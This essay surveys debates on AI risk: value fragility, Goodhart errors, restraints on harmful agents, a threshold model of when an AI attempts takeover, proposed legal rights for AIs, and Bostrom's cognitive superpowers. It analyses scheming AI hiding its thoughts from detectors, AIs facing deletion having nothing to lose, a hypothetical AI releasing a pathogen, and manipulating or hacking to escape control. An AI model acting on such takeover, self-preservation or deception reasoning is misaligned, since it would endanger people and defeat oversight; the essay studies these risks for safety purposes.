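A third reader thought that selection could produce AI that cares about others, as it did with people. Humans are good at reading one another, so someone who only pretends to care about friends tends to lose them, and it was easier for evolution to produce people who really do care. The overseers of an AI would have further advantages, because they could watch everything it did, look inside it and run the same situation many times. Byrnes was not persuaded, because he thought that keeping up a pretence is exhausting mainly for people who feel bad about it, and that a superintelligence would work out when humans might be watching.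 He also warned that if engineers detected scheming inside a system and trained against the signal, they might only teach the system to hide its thoughts.

AI systems might not need all the restraint that humans have. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't have to build systems with long-term aims that we would be happy to see them pursue to the extreme. It treats alien motives as less worrying at intermediate levels of capability, where AI could help make later systems safe. An assistant with odd preferences and no far-reaching plans may do that work well.

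A model that imitates human writing learns how people flatter, bully and hoard as well as how they keep promises, and it could acquire the taste for dominance that Zador and LeCun expected machines to lack. Some of Byrnes's readers thought he was too kind to humanity. One suspected that optimists about minds in general had spent too much time with unusually sweet and privileged friends. Another cited Caesar's campaigns in Gaul and factory farming as examples of how little people have cared about those they harmed. Byrnes answered that people would not normally call someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies a ruthless sociopath. But he heartily agreed that an AI could fall well short of sociopathy and still be callous and cruel towards humans.

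## Whether people's values are close enough to trust one another with total power

Some people who worry about AI think a superintelligence could share nearly all of our values and still create a future that we would consider worthless. If that is right, it is not clear that any of us would do better in the same position, since no two people have exactly the same values.

### Leaving out one value

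In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. He imagined minds that had almost all our values but lacked one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care what caused them, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A mind that placed no value on subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this last case was possible.

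Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence need not get bored or decide that its goals are silly, because the human tendency to do so is a quirk of our evolution rather than a law of minds. Any agent that wants as much as possible of something has to explore for a while to find out what works, but most such agents would then do best to repeat the best thing they had found. They would see no mistake in this, because they would judge it by their own goals. He gives a similar answer to people who would happily leave the galaxy to strange beings with purposes of their own. He would welcome strange beings too, but he thinks the wish for a varied and surprising future is itself a human value, and an agent without it would have no reason to bring such a future about.

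Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one omission would be ruinous, not that every omission would. Many readers took away a broader claim, which Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, describes as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Optimisation here means searching possible outcomes for the one that scores highest by some standard and then bringing it about. It becomes extreme when the agent can search and build almost anything. The broader claim matters more when comparing people, because everyone's values differ slightly from everyone else's, while hardly anyone lacks boredom altogether.

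### Human paperclippers

In "An even deeper atheism" (January 2024), Carlsmith explores where the broader claim leads, without endorsing it.

The argument starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In extremal Goodhart, a target tracks what we value in ordinary cases, but not when someone optimises the target to an extreme. In a small town, for example, busy restaurants tend to be good, so a visitor can sensibly choose a busy one. But the busiest place to eat in the whole country may well be a motorway service station rather than a good restaurant.

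A slightly wrong set of values might work the same way. It could match the right set across the limited range of outcomes that people normally choose between, but diverge from it across the much larger range open to a superintelligence. If the two sets were completely unrelated over that larger range, the best outcome by the wrong values would be no better, by the right ones, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to anyone.

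This reasoning isn't specific to machines, and it doesn't require values to differ by any minimum amount. Carlsmith therefore asks how many people it applies to. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with people having wonderful experiences inside machines. Yudkowsky considers both futures worthless. If those friends still held their views after careful reflection, they would be "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, meaning that he would value their ideal future about as little as a universe full of paperclips.

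Agreement about everyday morality is little reason to trust someone with total power. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who care most about rules agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to its extreme, Alexander suggests, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us spend all our time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering, would diverge, though they often read the same blogs and reason in the same style. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians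 would try to fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarians would try to empty it. Carlsmith wonders whether the classical utilitarians would then split again over slightly different conceptions of pleasure.

Selfishness creates a simpler problem. Two complete egoists could have identical psychologies and still want incompatible things, because each wants the good things for himself. Most people are not complete egoists, but many care far more about their own families and communities than about strangers.

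The last step applies the argument to a single person over time, whose values may change slightly after she reads a book or falls in love. If any small difference in values is ruinous, she can't trust the person she will be next year with total power, and her earlier selves should not have trusted her. She could trust only her present self, whose values would have changed by the time she took power.

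Carlsmith says Yudkowsky does not hold this view, and calls its assumptions questionable in many ways. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip-maker would, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a good place to live. One reader of the essay went further than the view it explores and distrusted even his own present self, because power corrupts. He said he could make progress on questions like these only among people with roughly as much power as he had.

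An argument that concludes people can trust only their present selves probably contains a mistake, most likely the inference that slightly different values are worthless.

### How much a small error costs

A simple calculation shows when that step works. Suppose an agent chooses among options on your behalf. Each option has a value to you and a score on the agent's own target. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and their correlation is 0.9. We measure value in standard deviations from the average, so an average option is worth 0 and about one option in six is worth more than 1.

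If you chose from 100 options yourself, the best would be worth about 2.51 on average. If the agent chose instead, its pick would average about 2.51 on its own target and, with a correlation of 0.9, about 0.9 × 2.51 = 2.26 to you. With a million options, you would get about 4.86 by choosing yourself and 4.38 by letting the agent choose. In both cases, you lose a tenth of the value because the agent's values differ from yours. But you would still get much more by letting the agent choose from a million options than by choosing from 100 yourself.

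Another agent might value almost every option exactly as you do but be badly wrong about one in ten thousand. Its errors on those options are drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. The correlation between its target and your values is still about 0.9.

| Number of options | You choose | Agent with small errors everywhere | Agent with rare, wild errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
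| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.05 |

With 100 options, the agent with rare errors is the better choice, because it will probably misjudge none of them. With a million options, it will misjudge about a hundred and prefer the one it overrates most, which is worth hardly more to you than an option picked at random. If you had only seen this agent make small decisions, you would have had good reason to trust it, mistakenly, with large ones.

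The wild errors resemble a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The bell curve has light tails. Of its draws at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than one in a hundred reach five.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general results of this kind. Let V be an option's true value and X the error, so that the agent's target is X + V. Suppose the agent picks at random from the options that score at least t, and let t rise. If V and X are independent, X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

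E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

If the error is heavy-tailed, selecting harder for the target eventually gets you no more value than a random choice would. But if the tails of the error are light enough, and there is no upper limit on how good an option can be, the expected value of the agent's choice grows without limit. This is because, with heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a fairly large error combined with a fairly high value. With light-tailed errors, an enormous error is so improbable that very high scores usually require some real value too. Thomas (2023) concluded in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that people shouldn't optimise too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, but can optimise as hard as they like if it is light-tailed.

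These theorems make the strong assumption that errors are unrelated to value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light tails are not enough without it. An option's value follows the bell curve. If the value is between −1 and 1, the agent's estimate has a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Otherwise, the estimate is exactly right. The agent is unbiased at every level of value, and its errors are light-tailed. But an excellent option can score 10 only if it is worth 10, which essentially never happens. A middling option needs only an error of 9 or more, which is rare but far more likely. So nearly all the options with very high scores are worth less than 1 to you, and you can't expect to get more than that, however hard the agent selects.

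This example is closer to what people fear about values, because the errors are concentrated in one kind of case. Smiling faces are a good sign of a happy party, but we could infer little about happiness from them in a world with more smiling dolls than people.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, systems that developers use during training to score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and when the researchers searched for text that the larger reward model would score unusually highly, they found nothing that it wildly overrated. This is mildly encouraging, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible texts, and neither reward model was large. Earlier experiments had found that training too hard against reward models makes a language model's answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend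 on the answer's quality.

Suppose an agent's valuation of every possible outcome is within a small amount ε of yours. Then you can lose no more than 2ε by letting it choose, however powerful it is and however hard it searches, because it can underrate your favourite outcome by at most ε and overrate its own by at most ε. A small difference in values is therefore ruinous only if it becomes a large difference for some outcome. Whether you could trust another person with total power then depends on whether their values would stay close to yours in situations neither of you has ever encountered, and nobody has much data on that.

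*On the fragility of values* argues that once someone has fully spelled out a set of values, mixing in another set does limited damage. An agent that maximised the sum of your utility and some other quantity would still run the world well, provided that you considered one unit of utility a small amount. On this account, values are fragile mainly when someone first tries to define them. A reader of the post added that a society can produce a lot of something without aiming to, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide.

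### Grace's region of acceptable values

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human values cover a region, rather than a single point that an AI must hit exactly, because different people would probably still have somewhat different values after any amount of reflection. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future under its control should be no worse, on average, than one determined by some other human. Grace admits that this might be a huge loss compared with a future determined by your own values, but points out that control by other people would then be a problem too, not just control by AI.

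She makes a similar point about a single person's values. If you spent years working out what you really value, the result might depend on arbitrary details of how the process went. A slightly misaligned AI could then have the same values as a version of you who had read the same books in a different order. If we are willing to accept our own future selves, we already accept some variation in values.

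Grace describes a larger region that includes people with worse values whose circumstances restrain them. Particularly evil people don't do anything too objectionable most of the time, because it isn't in their interests. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable agents. It might disappear for an agent with total power, since nobody could punish that agent or refuse to deal with it. So when we decide whom to trust with total power, we can rely only on their values.

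Grace replies to *Value is Fragile* that its examples remove a whole component of human values, and that machine learning rarely goes wrong in that way. A child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs hardly ever does. Leaving out boredom, one of the essay's examples, is the sort of mistake a person might make when writing down human values from memory. Grace thinks an AI that learned from examples would be more likely to value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, and she doesn't know how to describe a catastrophic difference that small.

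This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's original examples. A language model trained on novels and diaries has plenty of material about boredom to learn from. But a face generator produces typical faces and is judged on how typical they look, whereas a ruler with unlimited power would look for the best possible world by its own standards. A system that draws ordinary faces almost perfectly could still rate a bizarre image as the most face-like one possible, just as the agent with rare errors does well with 100 options and badly with a million.

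Grace also raises the problem that training might accidentally produce a system that hides its real goals, as Yudkowsky's paperclip-maker would, and that those goals could be almost anything. Her comparison with faces doesn't address this, because it is about how accurately a system learns. An accurate understanding of human values would only make it easier for such a system to pretend to share them.

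### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

Some people think humans could trust one another with power because their values would converge if they knew more and reflected carefully. Carlsmith points out that convergence and fragility are separate questions. Two people who disagree now might end up with the same values, and then it wouldn't matter how fragile values are. Or they might still disagree, but in ways that made little difference to how good each would find the other's ideal world. People would be paperclippers to one another only if their values failed to converge and the remaining differences were ruinous.

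People's values might converge because people have similar bodies, genes and brains, and grow up in broadly similar ways. Yudkowsky has suggested that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with everyone else if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that cured him. Yudkowsky acknowledges that some psychopaths might refuse the pill.

Carlsmith calls the convergence of people's values a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People's beliefs about the world tend to converge because wrong predictions tend to fail. An engineer who miscalculates a load, for example, may see the bridge fall down. No similar failure corrects someone whose values are consistent but unusual. Yudkowsky uses this point to argue that an AI's values could drift almost anywhere as it reflected. His colleague Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of parts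 with no clear goal, so what they end up wanting will depend on details of how they organize those parts. Carlsmith observes that this description also fits people.

There is little direct evidence on whether people's values would converge with reflection, because nobody has reflected for a thousand years with perfect information. Moral philosophers have reflected more than most people and still disagree about utilitarianism, which counts slightly against quick convergence. Anecdotes are even less helpful. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought most people's ideal future would resemble the life of a British lottery winner. According to a tabloid, the man had spent his millions on cocaine and orgies. Another reader looked him up and found that he had given his mother, his aunt and his sister a million pounds each.

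A third reader suspected that abstract theories have little influence on what people do. In surveys, people disagree sharply about whether to endanger one life to save ten. The reader guessed that people would behave much more alike if they had to make such decisions regularly, as leaders do. If so, Carlsmith's utilitarian friends behave more like everyone else than their theories suggest. But that might change if unlimited power let them put their theories into practice.

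People's values may not need to converge for one person's rule to be tolerable to others. All humans need air, food and a bearable temperature, so almost any human ruler would want to keep the Earth habitable, at least for a time. Most also want company. An AI would not need any of these things, though it might care about them for other reasons.

Many people also want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. A grandmother who finds football tedious will still drive her grandson to a match because he loves it. If a ruler cared about others this way, differences in taste would do much less harm, because the ruler would partly want everyone else to get what they wanted. The reader who proposed this thought it plausible, though not obvious, that a well-chosen person would still have such concern after reflection. Carlsmith agrees that a little of this niceness could fairly easily make the fragility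 claim false.

People are also easier to trust with total power if their wants are modest. Making at least one paperclip and making as many as possible sound like very similar goals, but only the second needs the whole universe. Much of what people want is limited in the same way as the first. A long and happy life for one's family would take a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources. Another reader imagined a world in which everyone wanted tasty food and nobody cared whether anyone else starved. Even there, people could all agree to build a machine that fed everyone.

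An AI would lack the biology that humans share, but there is no obvious reason it couldn't have modest wants or care about what others want. Carlsmith asks why developers couldn't give an AI values that can be satisfied, if that is what makes human values safe. This might be difficult, but small differences in values wouldn't be the reason.

### What the symmetry shows

It is inconsistent to hold AIs to a stricter standard than people when their values differ from ours by the same amount. Someone who thinks any small difference in an AI's values would be ruinous should be just as unwilling to give total power to another person, whether a dictator, an elected president or the head of a careful AI company. Someone who would trust a decent stranger with total power must think some differences in values are tolerable, and should accept similarly small differences in an AI.

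It is consistent to think that an AI's values won't differ from ours in the same way that people's values differ from one another. Byrnes expects systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning to lack the concern for others that makes most people bearable, whereas Grace thinks training on human examples may bring an AI's values quite close to ours. They disagree about what training produces. The fragility of value can't settle this, because the argument from fragility starts from a difference in values and doesn't establish how large that difference will be.

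The fact that people with different values already live together doesn't settle the question either. One of Carlsmith's readers argued that if adding agents with different values made the rest of us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, which he doubted. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that different values are harmful in themselves. But we have only seen one another choose among the options in the first row of the table, so we don't know who would do well with those in the last.

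We therefore have little evidence either that every small difference in values would be ruinous or that the differences between people would be safe. A mistake about this would also be permanent, because a ruler with total power could prevent anyone from correcting it. This seems a good enough reason not to give anyone total power, even for those who think most people would use it well. Carlsmith draws a similar lesson, that the alignment problem starts to look less like a problem about values and more like one about the balance of power.

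## What restrains people with harmful aims

An accountant who could empty her firm's pension fund may leave it alone because she fears the auditors, needs the job, or couldn't face her colleagues afterwards. Each of these is a restraint, something that keeps an agent with harmful aims from acting on them. People usually survive one another's bad intentions because someone who gets past one restraint tends to run into another. Some restraints would weaken as an agent grew stronger than everyone else. Others come from human bodies and upbringing, and may never apply to an AI.

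### Five restraints

Even the strongest person has to sleep, and a few weaker people could kill him while he did. Anyone who wants more than he can take by himself, even a dictator, also needs helpers, who may refuse, inform on him or demand a share. These restraints depend on relative power. They would bind an AI only while people and other AIs could resist it, or while it needed people to keep the electricity on. An AI's helpers might also be less likely to turn against it if they were copies of it. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one system, if they had identical goals and could coordinate, would in effect be a single decision-maker.

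Gains from trade restrain even people who feel no goodwill. A greengrocer who despises her customers still sells them apples, because over the years she will earn more by serving them than by robbing them. This works only while the customers have something she wants that is easier to buy than to seize, so the restraint weakens as one side gets better at seizing. It also requires that the person who decides to seize bears the resulting loss. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took everything its victims owned and spent the money on finding more victims. The merchants it ruined had been very valuable to Portugal, but that loss fell mostly on people outside the Inquisition. An AI would have reason to trade with people for as long as they owned things it needed, such as computers.

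Law and repeated dealings make trade possible between people who would otherwise cheat. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest sale, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller has a similar temptation to cheat, so no sale takes place and each ends up with 1. If a court can make the cheater pay compensation, cheating yields only 2, and both do better by keeping their word. Reputation can also keep them honest without a court if they expect to meet again.

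Law also depends on relative power, but less directly. A billionaire who could ruin any of his neighbours still obeys the police, because the rest of society backs them. Law could therefore restrain an AI that was stronger than any one person, unless the AI could defeat or evade the institutions that enforce the law. But the AI would need to have something a court could take away, and the court would need to know which AI to punish. Identifying the AI is harder if it can run under another name on someone else's computer.

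Mortality restrains everyone, however powerful. A cruel ruler dies within a few decades of taking power, and his heirs often want something different. Few people would begin a conquest that needed two hundred years. An AI with backup copies need not die, and it could wait for an opportunity much longer than a human conspirator could. Companies routinely replace old models with new ones, which is a little like mortality, but this may not make the old ones safer. A model about to be replaced may have little to lose, just as someone with a month to live has little to fear from a prison sentence.

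Most people would also feel terrible about hurting someone, or about what their friends would think of them. A nurse alone at night with an unconscious patient has complete power over him, and the patient is nearly always safe. So conscience can work without any balance of power. The wish to belong is more fragile, because a powerful person can choose his company and stop caring what his victims think. An AI would have these motives only if its training produced them. Byrnes doubts that it would, but several of his readers think it possible. Of the five restraints, conscience could best hold back an agent that was immortal, self-sufficient and stronger than everyone else combined.

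### When an attempt is worth the risk

A simple model shows how the restraints combine. Suppose an agent can go on cooperating, which is worth C to it, or can attempt a takeover. Success is worth W and failure is worth F. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. This is more than C when

p > (C − F) / (W − F)

The right-hand side is the agent's threshold. If its chance of success is lower than this, it does better by cooperating.

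| Agent | C | W | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has much to gain from a takeover | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Is nearly satisfied already | 10 | 12 | 0 | 83% |
| Has much to gain, but dislikes seizing power | 10 | 95 | −5 | 15% |
| Has much to gain, but faces a severe punishment | 10 | 100 | −100 | 55% |
| Expects deletion even if it cooperates | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

In the third row, the agent's dislike of seizing power lowers its payoff by 5 whether or not the attempt succeeds. A dislike of that size restrains the agent much less than contentment does. The agent in the last row has nothing to lose, so it should try even if its chances are tiny.

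In the model, relative power mainly affects p, the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds. An ordinary person's chance of taking over the world is so close to zero that almost any life is better than trying. With a 99 per cent chance, the agent in the first row would value an attempt at 99. It would hold back only if its dislike of seizing power lowered that value by at least 89. Even the nearly satisfied agent would try, though its average gain would be less than 2.

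*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes the same choice using five factors. "Non-takeover satisfaction" is how much the AI values its best peaceful option, which is C. "Ambition" is how much it values the world it would end up controlling, and "inhibition" is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain control. Ambition and inhibition together make up W. "Failed-takeover aversion" determines F, and the fifth factor is the chance of success.

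His framework also sets conditions that an AI must meet before the sum matters. The AI has to make plans, carry them out and include takeover among the plans it considers. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. For example, a robot that must deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy, with many routes to near-certain success. Without that assumption, the details of an AI's motives matter much more. He recalls Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is asked to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that the paperclip exists, and a failed takeover would mean losing it, then the attempt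 makes sense only if its chance of success is at least 99.9 per cent.

The value of W also depends on the kind of takeover available. Someone might enjoy ruling a flourishing kingdom but not want one he could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed other AIs' help would have to share the proceeds with them.

Inhibitions work better when there are few routes to power. An AI that has learned not to lie might still mislead people in ways it doesn't count as lying, much as a tax adviser finds arrangements the law doesn't forbid. If thousands of routes are open, some will probably get around any rule. But Carlsmith thinks fairly crude training against hacking and deception might be enough if the only routes involve hacking data centres and deceiving staff. How well conscience restrains an agent therefore depends partly on how powerful the agent is, because a more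 capable agent has more ways of satisfying its conscience while getting what it wants.

In the model, the agent correctly judges its chances of success. But people often misjudge theirs, and the leaders of a hopeless coup can still kill many people before it fails.

### Is every newcomer a threat?

Barnett thinks that takeover will usually be a bad choice even for agents that care nothing about us. In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, he argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and lawfully buy an enormous number of them. A war would be expensive, other AIs would have reasons to resist, and the AI might be shut down permanently if it lost. He added that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink. In the model, if W fell below C, no chance of success would be high enough to make takeover worthwhile.

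Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that the classic argument's premise that takeover would be easy already rules out these drawbacks. Barnett answered that something can be easy and still not be worth doing. This is true, but an agent that is almost sure to win needs only a slight gain to make the attempt worthwhile. Kokotajlo also pointed out that a takeover need not be violent, since AIs might spread an ideology so compelling that people would accept starvation to support the robot economy. Barnett conceded that his argument did not cover people peacefully handing over control.

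Barnett's main evidence is a comparison with ordinary population growth, which he made in reply to Carlsmith's essay about human paperclippers. Each new person reduces everyone else's share of the world's power, but Barnett doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion, partly because more people produce more inventions and trade. He also doubted that he would be worse off in a world with 80 billion human-level agents, nine-tenths of them AIs. But he allowed that such a world could end very badly if the AIs were warlike or formed a natural coalition against people.

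Byrnes replied that Carlsmith was writing about people who become dictators of the universe, not about ordinary population growth. He also gave another explanation of why newcomers are mostly harmless, which is that hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere and most people care about one another's wishes for their own sake. He thought even the 1 per cent or so who lack this concern do plenty of damage, and he expected a catastrophe if 90 per cent of a much larger population were like them.

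Barnett answered with Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the baker's self-interest, not his benevolence. Even a completely selfish baker would sell bread, obey the law and protect his reputation. Byrnes agreed that bakers mainly want to earn money, but said that an economy also needs most people to behave decently when nobody is looking. He noted that frauds succeed because there is so much trust to exploit.

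Barnett's argument shows that differing values need not cause harm. It can't show that the newcomers' character doesn't matter, because nearly all newcomers so far have had a conscience and none could overpower everyone else. In reply, Byrnes explains why the record of population growth may not extend to agents without a conscience, though whether AIs will lack one is a separate question.

It is also hard to tell how much of the peace comes from conscience and how much from fear of the consequences. Barnett has pointed out that a great many students used ChatGPT to cheat once it made cheating easy and hard to detect. This suggests that conscience does little to prevent minor wrongs. But very few people poison a neighbour's dog, though most could do it without much risk of getting caught.

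Byrnes has also described a crime that fear of punishment might not prevent. An AI could double its wealth if the people on the other side of a contract fell ill and died, and it can secretly start a pandemic with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. In the model, suppose the AI's current position (C) is worth 10, success (W) is worth 20, and getting caught (F) is worth 0 because the AI loses everything. The AI then acts if its chance of success is above 50 per cent, and since that chance is 60 per cent, it releases the pathogen. If getting caught were worth −10, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent and the AI would hold back. A human criminal in the same position would also risk catching the disease, which the AI would not.

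### A balance that leaves people out

Carlsmith describes alignment as partly a balance-of-power problem, drawing on how people lived together before AI. They relied on checks and balances as well as shared norms, so they did not need to know what their neighbours would do as dictators.

He doesn't think this description makes the problem easier, because AI might destroy the balances people rely on. He also warns that having many competing AIs would not necessarily help. He imagines AIs that want staples, AIs that want thumbtacks and so on fighting and trading with one another, with none able to dominate the rest. This might be better than a world with only one such AI, but all the people might still be dead. Similarly, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves in the eighteenth century partly by dividing up Poland.

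Yudkowsky similarly thinks that very powerful AIs with different aims may well strike a bargain with each other, but that people will have no place in it because they will have nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith thinks the details are debatable but sympathizes with the general worry. He concludes that whatever is good in the world needs enough power to protect itself, though it doesn't need to rule everything.

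Barnett is more hopeful, because he doubts AIs would see themselves as one side and people as the other. He also thinks AIs would have selfish reasons to respect people's property. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people expect to be old one day and don't want to set a precedent. Each AI can likewise expect newer models to overtake it, so it might want firm rules against taking property from obsolete agents. But no AI will become a human, so a rule that covered only obsolete AIs would protect it just as well.

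### Giving AIs something to lose

If an AI's threshold depends on C, people could make takeover less attractive by making cooperation more beneficial to the AI. Salib and Goldstein propose doing this by giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which companies already have.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the government will back the company. The AI then has reason to disable anyone who might intervene. They represent this with the following payoffs.

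| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down (the last row of the earlier table, where C and F are equal). A promise not to shut it down would be hard to believe, since people could break it whenever keeping it became inconvenient. The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach.

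An ordinary court could, however, enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every deal, after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The AI would then have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could also begin to deter it.

Salib and Goldstein's numbers are only illustrative, but there are two problems with how the argument uses them. Contracts don't remove the incentive to attack an opponent who is about to attack you, since attacking still yields 1,000 instead of nothing. So the arrangement also requires each side to believe that the other prefers peace. The total from trade also leaves out the possibility that the deals will stop. Salib and Goldstein say that counting later gains for less would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if there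 is a one in a thousand chance after each deal that trade will end, more deals can't raise the expected total above 3,000. The deals have to be large enough, or the arrangement secure enough, for trade to be worth more than seizing everything at once.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of wars between countries also find that trade makes them less likely. But all this evidence comes from groups of people, none of whom could do without human labour. That is an important limitation, because Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal would not protect people once they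 had nothing left to offer. AIs might still want to buy people's land or machines, but only until the AIs owned them.

Salib and Goldstein hope that human labour will stay valuable for a long time, even if AIs become better at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

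Whether this would happen depends on what the AI is short of. It is unlikely to be short of time, since it can copy itself. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has to compete with people for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve.

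Even when people's labour has some value, others may gain more by robbing them than by hiring them. Comparative advantage shows only that Alice is better off hiring Betty than doing without her. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, but Betty's house is worth far more than that, and the law and Alice's conscience stop her from taking it.

Barnett has cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war between rational opponents is a failure of bargaining, because both could do better by agreeing to the likely result without fighting. Byrnes replied that such an agreement between people and AIs might amount to extortion. As people grew weaker, the terms would get worse, until the AIs' best offer was a painless death in return for not resisting. So even if bargaining always prevented war, people would still need some power to get acceptable terms.

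Legal rights could also let AIs build up wealth that would later help them win, raising p along with C. Salib and Goldstein consider this worry but think that legal rights would still make people safer overall. That seems most plausible for AIs of roughly human ability, which could earn a lot by trading and would face a serious risk of failure if they rebelled.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Restraints on people sometimes fail too. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

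Most of the usual restraints had little effect on the sect. Its members had money and education, and many had given up careers and families to join, so they had something to gain from ordinary life. The law did not stop them in time, although they had committed murders years before the gas attacks. The wish to belong probably made things worse, because they wanted the approval of the people planning the killings.

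The sect's lack of skill was the main limit on the death toll. Its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin had killed no one, and the sarin it used on the subway was impure and crudely dispersed. In terms of the threshold model, the sect's members were willing to attack, but their low chance of success protected other people.

Salib and Goldstein cite the Matsumoto attack as an example of terrorists' interest in weapons that can kill many people. They argue that AI systems that could do most of the work would make mass killing much cheaper, and that terrorists would no longer need to recruit experts who shared their beliefs. Unless its developers had trained it to refuse, an AI that was intent-aligned with the group would be more dependable than a human expert, who can make mistakes, lose his nerve or go to the police. Salib and Goldstein think it unclear whether existing counter-terrorism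 methods would be enough to contain the risk.

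## Whether AI could become far more powerful than everyone else

A lack of skill held back Aum Shinrikyo, but it might not hold back a misaligned AI, which could gain abilities that no person or group has ever had. The standard reply to the reassuring argument depends on this possibility.

The claim that an AI could become far more powerful than everyone else might mean that it would be more capable than any one person, any existing organisation, or the rest of the world combined, including other AIs and the people who use them. An argument for the first is easily mistaken for an argument for the third. The kind of ability also matters, since a calculator can outdo any mathematician at long division without being dangerous. Small forces have sometimes overthrown large states, so an AI might be able to take over without being stronger than everyone else combined, but it would then need luck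 or opponents who failed to work together.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the abilities that would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. He called them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives six:

- Intelligence amplification, which the AI would use to make itself more intelligent.
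- Strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation, to win support and get people to do what it wanted, including letting it out of their control.
- Hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure, or to escape.
- Technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, to earn money that it could spend on the takeover.

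Bostrom says an AI has a superpower in an area such as hacking only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. For example, an AI that could break into any one bank would not have a hacking superpower if the world's security engineers, using their own AI systems, could usually keep it out of the others.

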